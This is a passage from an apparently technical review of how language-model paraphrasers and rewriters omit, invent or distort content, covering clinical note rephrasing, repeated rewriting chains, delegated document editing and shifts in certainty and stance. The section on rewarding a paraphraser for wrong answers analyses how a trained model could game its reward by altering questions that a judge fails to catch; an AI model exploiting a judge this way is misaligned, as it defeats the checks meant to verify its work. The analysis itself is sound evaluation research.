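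The test can miss a change in meaning when its query is inexact. In one of the paper's examples, the query for a question about restaurants with "more than 100 reviews" selects those with 100 or more, so a rewording with "at least 100 reviews" would pass.

Xu and colleagues list the faults they found in the generator's raw output:

- Some rewordings were ungrammatical or meaningless.
- Some called for a different valid query, or changed a number or a name.
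- Some showed a lack of world knowledge. "I'm looking for the book the dark forest" gives a title, but with "in" before "the dark forest" it gives a place.
- Some were interchangeable in everyday use but not in the application. "Restaurants near me" and "restaurants close to my home" need different queries whenever the user is out.
- Some repeated errors from an earlier automatic step, such as "grade" for a hotel's "stars", and further paraphrasing amplified them.

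People make such errors too. Xu and colleagues cite SEMPRE, a 2015 project by Wang and colleagues in which crowd workers reworded machine-made questions and changed the query in 17% of their paraphrases. The rate may be lower when people reword natural sentences, since template questions are often clumsy and easy to misread. Requiring a paraphrase to keep the exact query is also a stricter standard than a yes/no judgment of similar meaning.

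### How much the query filter helps

Parsers trained with AutoQA's filtered paraphrases produced the right query 67.4% of the time on the development questions for six databases. Without the filter, accuracy fell to 49.3%, below the 59.1% achieved with no paraphrased questions. Even the unfiltered run removed paraphrases whose names and numbers did not match the query, so much of the damage came from errors that comparing names and numbers cannot find.

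The filter's main weakness is that it rejects any correct paraphrase that its parser cannot yet parse. Repeating the cycle helps, because a parser that has learned from "I'm looking for Tom Hanks movies with the most actors in them" may then be able to parse "What is the Tom Hanks movie with the biggest cast?" But the filter is still most likely to reject the rewordings least like the templates, so the set it keeps is narrower than the set of correct paraphrases.

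Xu and colleagues expect few wrong paraphrases to pass, because a parser choosing among so many possible queries would rarely produce the right one by luck. This argument applies to random mistakes but not systematic ones. If a parser has learned to interpret every mention of a nearby restaurant as "near the user's home", it will always accept "near me" as a paraphrase of "near my home", and the next parser will learn the same error. The method also requires an exact query for every source text, which news reports and film reviews do not have.

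### Rewarding a paraphraser for wrong answers

For ordinary questions, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a language model to judge intent. It aims to train a paraphraser that rewords questions without changing their meaning but causes other models to answer them wrongly. The paraphraser starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and learns by trial and error in two stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each rewording asks the same question as the original. A rewording earns nothing if it fails this check and 1 point if it passes, plus up to 1 more for differing from the other candidates. In the second stage, another copy of Qwen2.5-3B also answers the reworded question. If its answer is wrong, the paraphraser earns 1 or 2 extra points, depending on how wrong the answer is. If the answer is right, the paraphraser earns nothing, however good the rewording.

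On TruthfulQA, the judge accepted 64.7% of the original model's rewordings, 80.4% after the first stage and 87.5% after the second. It accepted 96.4% of the rewordings from DeepSeek-V3, which was prompted without special training, but these were slightly less varied. In a human check of 500 pairs, made up of five rewordings of each of 100 questions, the corresponding acceptance rate was 83%. With so few questions, that figure is compatible with the judge's 87.5%, but it means that about one rewording in six changed the question.

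The second stage creates an incentive to cheat. If the paraphraser alters what a question asks, the answering model will usually give an answer that does not match the reference, and this counts as a success if the judge misses the alteration. Let w be the chance that a sound rewording leads to a wrong answer, and s the chance that the judge passes an altered question. If an altered question always leads to a mismatch and every success earns the same reward, then altering the question pays better whenever

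s > w.

The training conditions made w large. After the first stage, about half of the accepted rewordings on TruthfulQA caused Qwen2.5-3B to miss a question it had answered correctly. Altering the question would therefore have been worthwhile only if the judge accepted more than half of the alterations. This may be why the acceptance rate rose in the second stage instead of falling. The extra training under the same judge may also have helped. Some of the gain may come from learning what that judge tends to accept, since two other language models accepted slightly fewer of the rewordings, 83.7% and 85.8%.

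With a stronger answering model, w shrinks and the incentive grows. When GPT-5 saw one accepted rewording of each TruthfulQA question it had first answered correctly, it missed only 6.2%. If the 4.5-point gap between the judge and the human annotators consisted entirely of altered questions that the judge had passed, these could explain about 4.5 of the 6.2 points, and most of GPT-5's apparent failures would be correct answers to different questions. The same gap would explain little of the 55.1% that Llama 3.1 8B missed.

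One result in the study suggests that most of the accepted rewordings kept the original meaning. The researchers trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on rewordings of questions from the SimpleQuestions collection, each paired with the original question's answer. They then tested it on up to eight rewordings of each question by DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions for which it answered every accepted rewording correctly rose from 5.7% to 18.3%. That gain would be unlikely if most of the training questions had changed meaning and so been paired with wrong answers, although a smaller share of such errors could go unnoticed.

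The paraphraser's prompt adds to the risk by calling for "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggesting double negatives as one option. "Which drug cured the patient?" might become "Which drug did not fail to cure the patient?", which preserves the meaning only if both negations remain.

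## Omitted details and repeated rewriting

A paraphrase generator can lose information without writing anything false. The running example is "At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks." If the generator drops "of the 40", the source entails the shorter sentence, but not the reverse. A check that tests only whether the source entails the rewording will accept it. Many people would too, since the everyday sense of paraphrase is looser than two-way entailment.

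Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a text establishes some claim c, so that the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the text entails c. If the source x entails the rewording y, then

y ⊨ c implies x ⊨ c.

An omission of this kind can therefore only change a "yes" for the source into a "no" for the rewording, and it does so when the claim depends on the missing detail. The table tests the claims that at least a quarter of the group had not responded within six weeks and that some patients had still not responded by week eight.

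| Text | Does the source entail it? | A quarter had not responded within six weeks? | Some had not responded by week eight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | – | Yes | No |
| At least 12 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Yes | **No** | No |
| Some of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Yes | **No** | No |
| At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin. | No | Yes | **Yes** |

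The last rewording also omits something, but the negation makes the shorter sentence the stronger claim, so the label changes from "no" to "yes".

### What rephrased clinical notes lose

The largest test of omission uses hospital records. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small open models rephrase 4.6 million de-identified notes as "high-quality" text. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion parameters, and they rephrased the notes either whole or in chunks of about 150 words.

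To find out what survived rephrasing, Liu and colleagues trained one set of classifiers on the original notes and another on the rephrased ones, and tested each set on notes of its own kind. The classifiers did about as well with rephrased notes as with originals on three tasks that depended on the patient's overall condition: predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and the group used to classify the hospital stay. The fourth task was to assign every applicable diagnosis code from a list of about 8,000. The score for this task, which combines precision and recall, fell by 4% to 10% with rephrased notes. Rephrasing the notes in chunks recovered much of the loss.

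The difference probably arises because signs of severe illness appear throughout a note, while a diagnosis code may depend on a single phrase. Each classifier was trained on the kind of note it was tested on, so the results do not show that a classifier trained on original notes would give the same answers on rephrased ones.

Liu and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 2.5 to split a small sample of notes into more than 10,000 claims and check them. Precision is the share of claims in the rephrased note that the original entails, and recall is the share of claims in the original that the rephrased note entails. An omission that leaves everything else true lowers recall but not precision. In the table, "long" means more than 2,000 words. The last column is a rough estimate made by multiplying the average number of claims by the share that the original did not support.

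| Model and notes | Precision | Recall | Claims per note | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 | 7 |
| Llama, long notes, whole | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 | 10 |
| Llama, long notes, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 | 39 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 | 3 |
| Mistral, long notes, whole | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 | 8 |
| Mistral, long notes, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 | 16 |

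Llama lost more than two-thirds of the claims in long notes when it rephrased them whole. Rephrasing in chunks raised recall to 79% but roughly quadrupled the number of unsupported claims. Precision fell only slightly because the rephrased notes contained three times as many claims. Mistral gained much less from chunks, and its unsupported claims still doubled. Liu and colleagues attribute the extra errors to missing context, since a model that sees only one chunk may write something plausible when the relevant facts are in another.

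The rephrased notes therefore added unsupported claims as well as omitting details. If errors were independent, a Llama note with 68 claims and 90% precision would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing no unsupported claim. A researcher with a background in medical informatics examined sample outputs and found that the most common error was misreading the clinical context, followed by wrong measurements, confusion about time and invented claims. Some models made up names and dates that had been removed from the originals, and some mistook blood pressure values for breathing rates. The precision and recall figures are exploratory because they come from few notes and a single family of judging models, with no comparison by clinicians.

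Rewordings that lose information can still be useful as training data. When Liu and colleagues added Mistral's chunked versions to the original notes and tested on original notes, the score for 391 rare diagnosis codes rose from 0.036 to 0.104. This shows that enough of the rephrased notes still supported all their codes to help, but not that every note did.

### Shorter arguments and simpler sentences

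It is easier to measure how much shorter a text became than how much content it lost. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, prompted language models to improve student essays and other arguments. The texts became 4.7% to 37.4% shorter on average, except for a collection of very short arguments, which grew by about 40%, apparently because the models added detail.

These figures don't measure omission rates, because a shorter text can say the same thing in fewer words, and the models had to improve the arguments, which gave them more freedom than a request to paraphrase. In the student essays, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model merged sentences 3.1 times per text on average but deleted a whole sentence only 0.18 times. In three other sets of essays, it averaged 5.5 to 7.8 merges and 0.3 to 0.7 deletions. Any lost details therefore more likely disappeared in merged sentences, where a search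 for missing sentences would not find them.

The boundary between an acceptable cut and an error is even less clear in sentence simplification. Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification*, compared GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B, the small Llama-3.2-3B and Control-T5, an encoder-decoder model trained for the task. Annotators marked errors in 4,500 pairs of source and simplified sentences and discussed them until they agreed. The seven error categories included changing the meaning, inventing content and replacing an important name with a pronoun or vague description, but there was no separate category for omission.

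The larger language models chose words that changed the meaning much less often than Control-T5 did. Annotators found 94 such errors in GPT-4's 1,200 outputs and 59 in Qwen's, so at most 7.8% and 4.9% of the outputs contained one. Control-T5 made 176 in 900 outputs, or at most 19.6%. It also replaced names with vaguer expressions 104 times. In one output, "President Barack Obama" became "he", which no longer identifies the person.

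Omissions show up more clearly in a separate set of ratings, where annotators scored meaning preservation from 1 to 3. On sentences from Newsela, a collection of news articles simplified by professional editors, the averages were 2.66 for GPT-4, 2.62 for Qwen, 1.78 for Llama and 1.16 for Control-T5. The editors' versions averaged 1.67. Deletion is common in Newsela, and Wu and Arase wrote the models' instructions to encourage it, so a low score partly reflects the purpose of the task. Raters also found these sentences harder to judge. All three gave the same score to 67% of GPT-4's Newsela outputs and 59% of Qwen's, compared with 84% to 88% on the other collections.

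One Newsela sentence shows why omission and entailment need separate checks. In it, a man named Sun said that he owed his interest in history to his grandfather, who had taught him how people in old Beijing spoke and lived. Control-T5 cut what his grandfather had taught him, so its version is incomplete, but the source entails it. GPT-4, Qwen and Llama all kept something about old Beijing but dropped "Sun said", presenting his account as fact. Their versions keep more of the source's content, but the source does not entail them.

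### Why losses accumulate

Once a detail is missing, a later rewrite cannot reliably restore it from the output alone. Suppose one report says "within six weeks" and another "within six months", and a generator shortens both to the same sentence. A second generator that receives only that sentence cannot tell which report it came from. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. For a source x that a first pass turns into y₁ and a second into y₂,

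I(x; y₂) ≤ I(x; y₁),

where I measures how much one text reveals about another. The second generator may guess a time limit, but a wrong guess turns the omission into an alteration. Starting every new paraphrase from the original avoids this problem.

If each pass damages a text with probability p, independently of earlier passes, and no pass repairs earlier damage, the share of damaged texts after k passes is

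1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 3%, this gives 14% after five passes, 26% after ten and 95% after a hundred.

The formula overestimates the damage when some texts are harder to rewrite than others. If pᵢ is the probability that one pass damages text i, the share of texts damaged after k passes is one minus the average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, which is never more than the formula gives for the average p. For example, if every text has a 10% risk per pass, 65% are damaged after ten passes. If a fifth of the texts have a 50% risk and the rest have none, the average risk is still 10%, but only about 20% are damaged.

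Repeated rewriting can also reach a text that stops changing, as Google Translate's round-trip translations did in Kopanov and Atanasova's experiment. If a generator always returns that text unchanged, further passes add no errors.

Liu and colleagues rephrased clinical notes five times in a row. Classifiers predicted readmission about equally well after every round, but performance on diagnosis codes fell gradually, sometimes by a large margin, because the rewriting kept removing details that the codes depended on. Enough information about the patient's general condition remained to predict readmission.

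### What happened in longer chains

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) used small Llama and Mistral models to translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the English version into separate claims and checked whether the original supported them. The resulting score measures unsupported claims but not omissions, so a text that lost half its content would still score 1 if the rest stayed accurate.

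Translation through French, German and Dutch preserved meaning best and translation through Thai preserved it worst, and Mistral lost more meaning than Llama. In one Llama chain through Thai, a news sentence described a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After two rounds the car was only damaged, which is less specific but still true. After ten rounds the lorry was a bus and the pounds were dollars. By the fiftieth round, the fine had become compensation and an explosion had been added.

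More complicated chains deteriorated faster. When each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each step, the share of supported claims was 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred. If every claim had the same chance of surviving each round, a chance of about 75% would leave 5.4% after ten rounds but almost nothing after a hundred. Some claims may therefore be unusually stable, or new text may match the original by chance.

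Mohamed and colleagues also ran chains in which the models rephrased 30 news texts in English and were instructed to preserve the full meaning. Wording changed quickly, while factual accuracy declined more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. Accuracy declined faster when chains combined models. In translation through French at a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilised, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Prompts that forbade additions, omissions and changes reduced the loss. All the models had seven to nine billion parameters, so accuracy may decline much more slowly in current large models.

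### Damage during delegated editing

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested stronger models on longer documents. Their test covers 52 kinds of professional document, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code. They ask a model to edit a document and then, in a fresh session, to undo the edit. For example, the model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would recover the original document, so the test needs no reference answers.

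A separate program for each kind of document compares the recovered version with the original. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing it as 0.2 kg does not. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had lost about half the content on average. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about a quarter.

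A few bad round trips caused most of this damage. Laban and colleagues define a critical error as a round trip that lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these errors accounted for at least 80% of the damage for every model. The table compares the share of runs with at least one critical error to the formula's prediction, where p is the share after one round trip.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5: predicted | After 5: observed | After 10: predicted | After 10: observed |
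|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 28.5% | 26.6% | 48.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 52.1% | 40.4% | 77.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 77.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 55.4% | 57.4% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.3% | 76.7% | 69.2% | 94.6% | 79.5% |

The formula works fairly well for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 over five round trips, but it overestimates the damage for every model after ten. Differences in difficulty between documents would produce this pattern. So would reusing edits, which the test had to do because most documents had fewer than ten. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.4 kept 87% of the content after ten repetitions of the same round trip, compared with 67% when the edits varied. Repeated paraphrasing with one fixed instruction is closer to repeating the same edit, so its damage may also grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

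Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deletion and corruption by counting elements such as ingredients in the 38 kinds of document where this made sense. If eight of a recipe's ten ingredients remain and the score is 0.6, deletion accounts for 0.2 of the loss and corruption for the other 0.2. By this measure, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the damage for two of the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models mostly altered content that was still there, which is harder for a user to notice than a shorter document.

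The count can miss deletions. If a model removes one ingredient and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. The results differ partly because the first measure weighs the amount of damage and the second counts failures. By both measures, deletion seems less dominant in stronger models.

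The results are weak evidence about single paraphrases. The edits reorganise or convert documents and must be reversible, which excludes the stylistic rewriting that paraphrasing involves. The test measures only the combined result of an edit and its reversal, so it is impossible to tell which step caused an error, and a poor edit that is easy to undo can still score well. The models also received irrelevant documents with the one they had to edit, and removing these improved the final scores of four models by about 3 to 8 points.

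Longer documents also lost more content. In a smaller test without irrelevant documents, GPT-5.4 kept 97.3% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens, or word pieces, after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. For documents of about 10,000 tokens, it kept 90.1% and 59.9%. Most texts in paraphrase studies are shorter than 1,000 tokens, so a single rewording by a model of this strength probably loses less than the headline figure of a quarter.

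## Content and certainty added by instruction-tuned language models

LLM rewriters also add content to a text. When a user asks only for a rewording, the model may explain the source, add details typical of its genre, or smooth the tone. The output isn't necessarily longer, since the language models in Huber and Niklaus's study shortened most arguments.

Two stages of training probably contribute to these additions. A model first learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. Medical reports usually state an age, a blood pressure and any allergies, so a model that rewrites a patient's story as a report gives these items a high probability, even if the patient mentioned none of them. Developers then train the model to give responses that people find helpful. People who ask for help with a text often want a reason spelled out or a weak conclusion made firmer, but the habit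 of making these changes produces errors when the request is only to reword.

The results fall into three groups, which need separate checks.

| Effect | Source | Rewording | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact | At least 12 of the 40 patients did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks. | At least 12 of the 40 patients, **none of whom had a known drug allergy**, did not respond to amoxicillin within six weeks. | Rewording entails source |
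| Changed certainty | Resistant bacteria **may** explain the failures. | Resistant bacteria explain the failures. | Rewording entails source |
| Changed stance | Doctors here should **stop prescribing** amoxicillin. | Doctors here should **weigh the benefits and limits of** amoxicillin. | Neither way |

The second row reads "may" as "it is possible that". In conversation the word also signals doubt, which the rewording contradicts.

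A language model can smooth the tone of a text without changing its facts. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), which examines how language models rewrite personal narratives, contrasts "I can't stop crying" with "I cannot stop crying". Both are true in the same circumstances, but the second sounds more distant. The rewrites in the paper also replaced explicit reasoning with compressed, abstract interpretation, which can remove a cause or a conclusion.

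### Invented details in patients' stories

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, studied whether medical answers depend on how a patient talks. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each one as a clinician, as a patient under financial strain, and as a patient who describes illness through family, tradition and metaphor. All twelve open models they tested, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, answered less accurately when a patient told the case than when a clinician did.

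Singh, Deka and Chennareddy then had each model rewrite the story as a clinical case report and answer from the rewrite alone. They told the models to keep every symptom and number, leave out money worries, emotion and metaphor, and add nothing. One model could not produce usable rewrites, so the main results cover the other 11.

The models added details anyway. A program checked all 33,000 rewrites for ages and measurements that were missing from the story. In the two patient voices, 34% of rewrites gave a numeric age that the story did not, and half of these ages were at least eight years off. The rate of invention ranged from 5% of these rewrites for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. This range probably counts only invented measurements, such as blood pressures and doses, because a separate audit, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash compared 3,600 rewrites with their stories, found far more additions.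 Fact recall in the table is the share of a story's clinical facts that the rewrite kept.

| Voice of the story | Fact recall | Clinically relevant additions per rewrite | Rewrites with an invented measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.96 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Patient under financial strain | 0.84 | 3.1 | 29% |
| Patient using family, tradition and metaphor | 0.81 | 2.5 | 19% |

About 30% of the additions in the patient voices were stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". These record a denial where the patient had said nothing. A doctor who read that line might prescribe amoxicillin to a patient nobody had asked about allergies. Of the invented values, 12% matched the original exam question, which suggests that the models sometimes recalled it, although a normal temperature could also match by chance.

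With the question, model and fact recall held constant, each clinically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by 1.0 percentage point. At the rates in the table, additions lowered accuracy in the patient voices by about three points. Lost facts lowered it by about the same amount, since recall was 12 to 15 points lower in the patient voices than in the clinician's voice, and Singh, Deka and Chennareddy estimate that a ten-point drop in recall lowers accuracy by about 2.1 points.

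Rewriting still raised overall accuracy on the patient voices from 54.7% to 58.6%. An unfaithful rewording can therefore lead to the correct answer more often than the source does. These rates are weak evidence about plain paraphrasing, because the models had to change the register and drop part of the content. Clinicians also did not check the audit.

The first step of the experiment shows how a check for preserved facts can miss additions. Three physicians rated 300 of Gemini's retellings and flagged no omitted or altered facts. Three automatic judges, which listed new content instead, found at least one clinically relevant addition in 79% to 94% of the retellings in the patient voices. The instructions asked for 10% to 25% more words in these voices, but Gemini's retellings were about twice as long as the originals, which left more room for added content.

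### How to measure a change of certainty

Invented facts are easier to define than changes of certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, write the difference between a source x and its rewording y as

δ = c(y) − c(x),

where c, between 0 and 1, is how certain a text sounds about its claim. Their measure, certainty distortion, is the share of rewordings for which δ is not zero.

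Scoring each text separately did not work well. A classifier from earlier research gave "These findings suggested the importance of liver pathogenesis in SMA" a certainty of 0.997 and the same sentence with "strongly support" 0.999. With scores so close to the maximum, it could hardly register an increase. Belem and colleagues therefore compare the two texts directly, in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 mini receives the texts as A and B, without learning which is the source.
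2. It writes out what makes each text sound certain or uncertain, then chooses one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle.
3. A program repeats the question with the texts in the opposite order, because models can favor one position.
4. If both answers point to the same text, the milder answer counts. If they conflict, the pair counts as unchanged.

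To check this method, 129 people each compared how certain the texts sounded in 20 pairs, from a pool of 240. They often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's α (an agreement statistic similar to κ) of only about 0.25. The average person's judgments had a correlation of 0.34 with the mean of everyone else's, and GPT-5.4 mini's had a correlation of 0.47. The model therefore predicts the average reader's judgment better than a typical individual does, but that average is imprecise because people disagree.

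In an earlier control test, Belem and colleagues had language models edit scientific sentences to sound more certain, less certain or equally certain, then ran a three-answer version of the method on 100 pairs of each kind. It identified 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases, but reported a change in 13 of the pairs that should have had none. If the error rates are the same here, an observed distortion rate of 37.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 30%, and 64% to about 62%. This correction is rough, since the deliberate edits were probably easier to spot than accidental ones.

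### How often certainty shifts

The main experiment used 397 sentences that report scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a marker of uncertainty such as "suggests". Five models either paraphrased the sentences or rewrote them for a newspaper or a patient. The table gives the share of outputs whose certainty differed from the source's.

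| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

One X-ray report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for a wide space behind the breastbone. Qwen3's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. In another X-ray paraphrase, a heart that "appears top normal in size" became a heart of normal size.

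Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. There were exceptions in two tasks. In X-ray reports, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it, and on the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it roughly equally often. The bias also depends on the task. Averaged over the five models, 26.7% of the scientific paraphrases were more certain than their sources and 23.9% were less certain, compared with 39.7% and 24.6% of the news versions.

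Belem and colleagues sorted the sources by their starting certainty, because an average can hide a bias when some sources have no room to become more certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, while the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

Larger models did not reliably do better. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 had a rate of 55.7%, well below Haiku's 74.8%, but on X-ray paraphrases the two were nearly equal at 27.4% and 29.1%. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than its smallest version on news. Newer models may have improved, but these size comparisons give little reason to assume so.

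### Repeated paraphrase, decoding and instructions

When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray sentences repeatedly, each time starting from the previous paraphrase, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one pass and 40% after five. If every sentence had an independent 20% risk at each pass, the figure after five would be 67%. Growth may have been slower because sentences without a hedge (a word such as "may" that softens a claim) run less risk than those with several. Decreases in certainty stayed below 15% throughout for every model except Llama, so repeated paraphrasing mainly raised certainty.

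Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first pass, possibly because they had 1.54 markers of certainty or uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 4.84 in the X-ray sentences. More markers mean more chances to weaken a hedge in later passes, although Belem and colleagues caution that this does not establish the mechanism.

Greedy decoding raised the rate of distortion by 9% to 20%, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty. Mohamed and colleagues found the opposite for facts in translation chains, where a low temperature helped. Greedy decoding probably increases certainty for the same reason that beam search can repeat a systematic error. If a model gives "reflects" a probability of 55% and "may reflect" 45%, sampling drops the hedge 55% of the time, while greedy decoding drops it every time.

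Belem and colleagues reduced distortion, but did not eliminate it, by adding three requests to the prompt in turn: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news versions. The last request made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal, but about 40% of the outputs still differed from their sources. Some of these are probably false alarms, given the 13% in the control test.

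### Changed stance in revised essays

A rewriter can change a text's stance, the position it takes, while correcting its grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions, one of which was to revise for grammar.

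Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning by embedding each draft, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, and drawing an arrow from each original to its revision. The arrows for students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that even grammar edits significantly alter meaning.

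That conclusion is stronger than the grammar results alone support. The expert comments often concerned content, so following them could mean changing more than grammar. On one embedding model, GPT-5 mini's shift after a grammar edit was 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. On a second embedding model, its shift without comments was 0.051 for grammar, 0.240 for the "minimal" edit and 0.361 for expanding the essay. The "minimal" figure overstates the effect of light editing, because the instruction was to rewrite the essay and "keep to a similar word count".

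An embedding also mixes style with meaning. Making an essay more formal can shift its embedding a long way without changing its claims, while losing one "not" may barely shift it. The best evidence of changed meaning is therefore in individual examples. One student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps" from the conclusion. The conclusion is now firmer, but the reason given counts against it. Abdulhai and colleagues do not report how often grammar edits did this.

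They also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who had the model generate much of the text than among people without access. This is weaker evidence about rewriting, because the model often wrote the text from scratch. Participants also chose how much to use it, so those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

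### Which causes researchers have tested

Belem and colleagues tested whether changes in certainty occur because models strengthen claims they believe and weaken claims they doubt. They asked the models whether they supported each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes. The correlation was about −0.1, so belief does not explain the changes. Shorter outputs did not fully account for them, and the results with greedy decoding rule out random sampling as the cause.

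Another possible explanation is genre, since journalists often drop hedges and a model may copy the habit from its training text. As a rough check, Belem and colleagues applied their measure to human-written news versions of the same findings and found a rate of 23.9%, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. The comparison is not controlled, since the journalists had other aims and information, but copying the average journalist would not produce the models' rates. News conventions also cannot explain the changes in plain paraphrases.

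The evidence about preference training is the most indirect. This training commonly uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices between responses and then scores new ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with words that strengthen certainty 0.82, and statements with words that weaken it −1.86. By these averages, dropping "may" would raise a statement's score considerably, while adding "definitely" would lower it. The human choices fit this pattern, since people disfavored hedges and did not favor emphatic language. The same study found that models use more strengthening than weakening language after preference training, while earlier versions use more weakening language.

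Later work is consistent with this. The reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) all favored highly confident answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained an expression of uncertainty. But these experiments used answers to questions, not paraphrases. None of these studies includes a direct test, which would compare one model's paraphrases before and after preference training.

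A penalty on hedges also does not explain why heavy users of GPT-4o mini wrote more neutral essays. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on approval from many people favors text that convinces most readers, whatever the individual writer intended.

### When a change of certainty changes the label

Many small changes of certainty are not errors. For example, "may serve as" and "could function as" are interchangeable for most purposes. People rarely agree on such changes (α = 0.25), and GPT-5.4 mini sometimes treated a trivial difference as important when it compared such pairs. The 64% figure should therefore not be read as the share of bad paraphrases. But changing "may reflect COPD" to "reflects COPD" is an error, since the first can be true of a patient without the disease.

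For a classifier, what matters is whether the correct answer depends on the lost hedge. Without its hedge, the rewording y entails the source x, the reverse of most omissions. If the task is to decide whether a text establishes a claim, removing the hedge can therefore only turn a "no" into a "yes". If the task is to decide whether some evidence e supports the text, then

e ⊨ y implies e ⊨ x,

and removing the hedge can only turn a "yes" into a "no". Adding a hedge does the reverse in both tasks. The table applies this to the X-ray example.

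| Text | Is it about COPD? | Does it say that the patient has COPD? | Does an X-ray with several possible explanations support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The space behind the breastbone may reflect COPD. | Yes | No | Yes |
| The space behind the breastbone reflects COPD. | Yes | **Yes** | **No** |

Models that check claims against evidence rate hedged claims as more likely to be supported. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, 11 models judged whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. Rewriting claims in a cautious tone raised every model's estimated probability of support, by 0.02 to 0.06 for supported claims and by 0.02 to 0.09 for refuted claims. Accuracy mostly did not change significantly, because small shifts seldom move an estimate across the model's decision threshold. An increase can be reasonable, since "approximately 46.6%" is true of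 more values than "46.6%".

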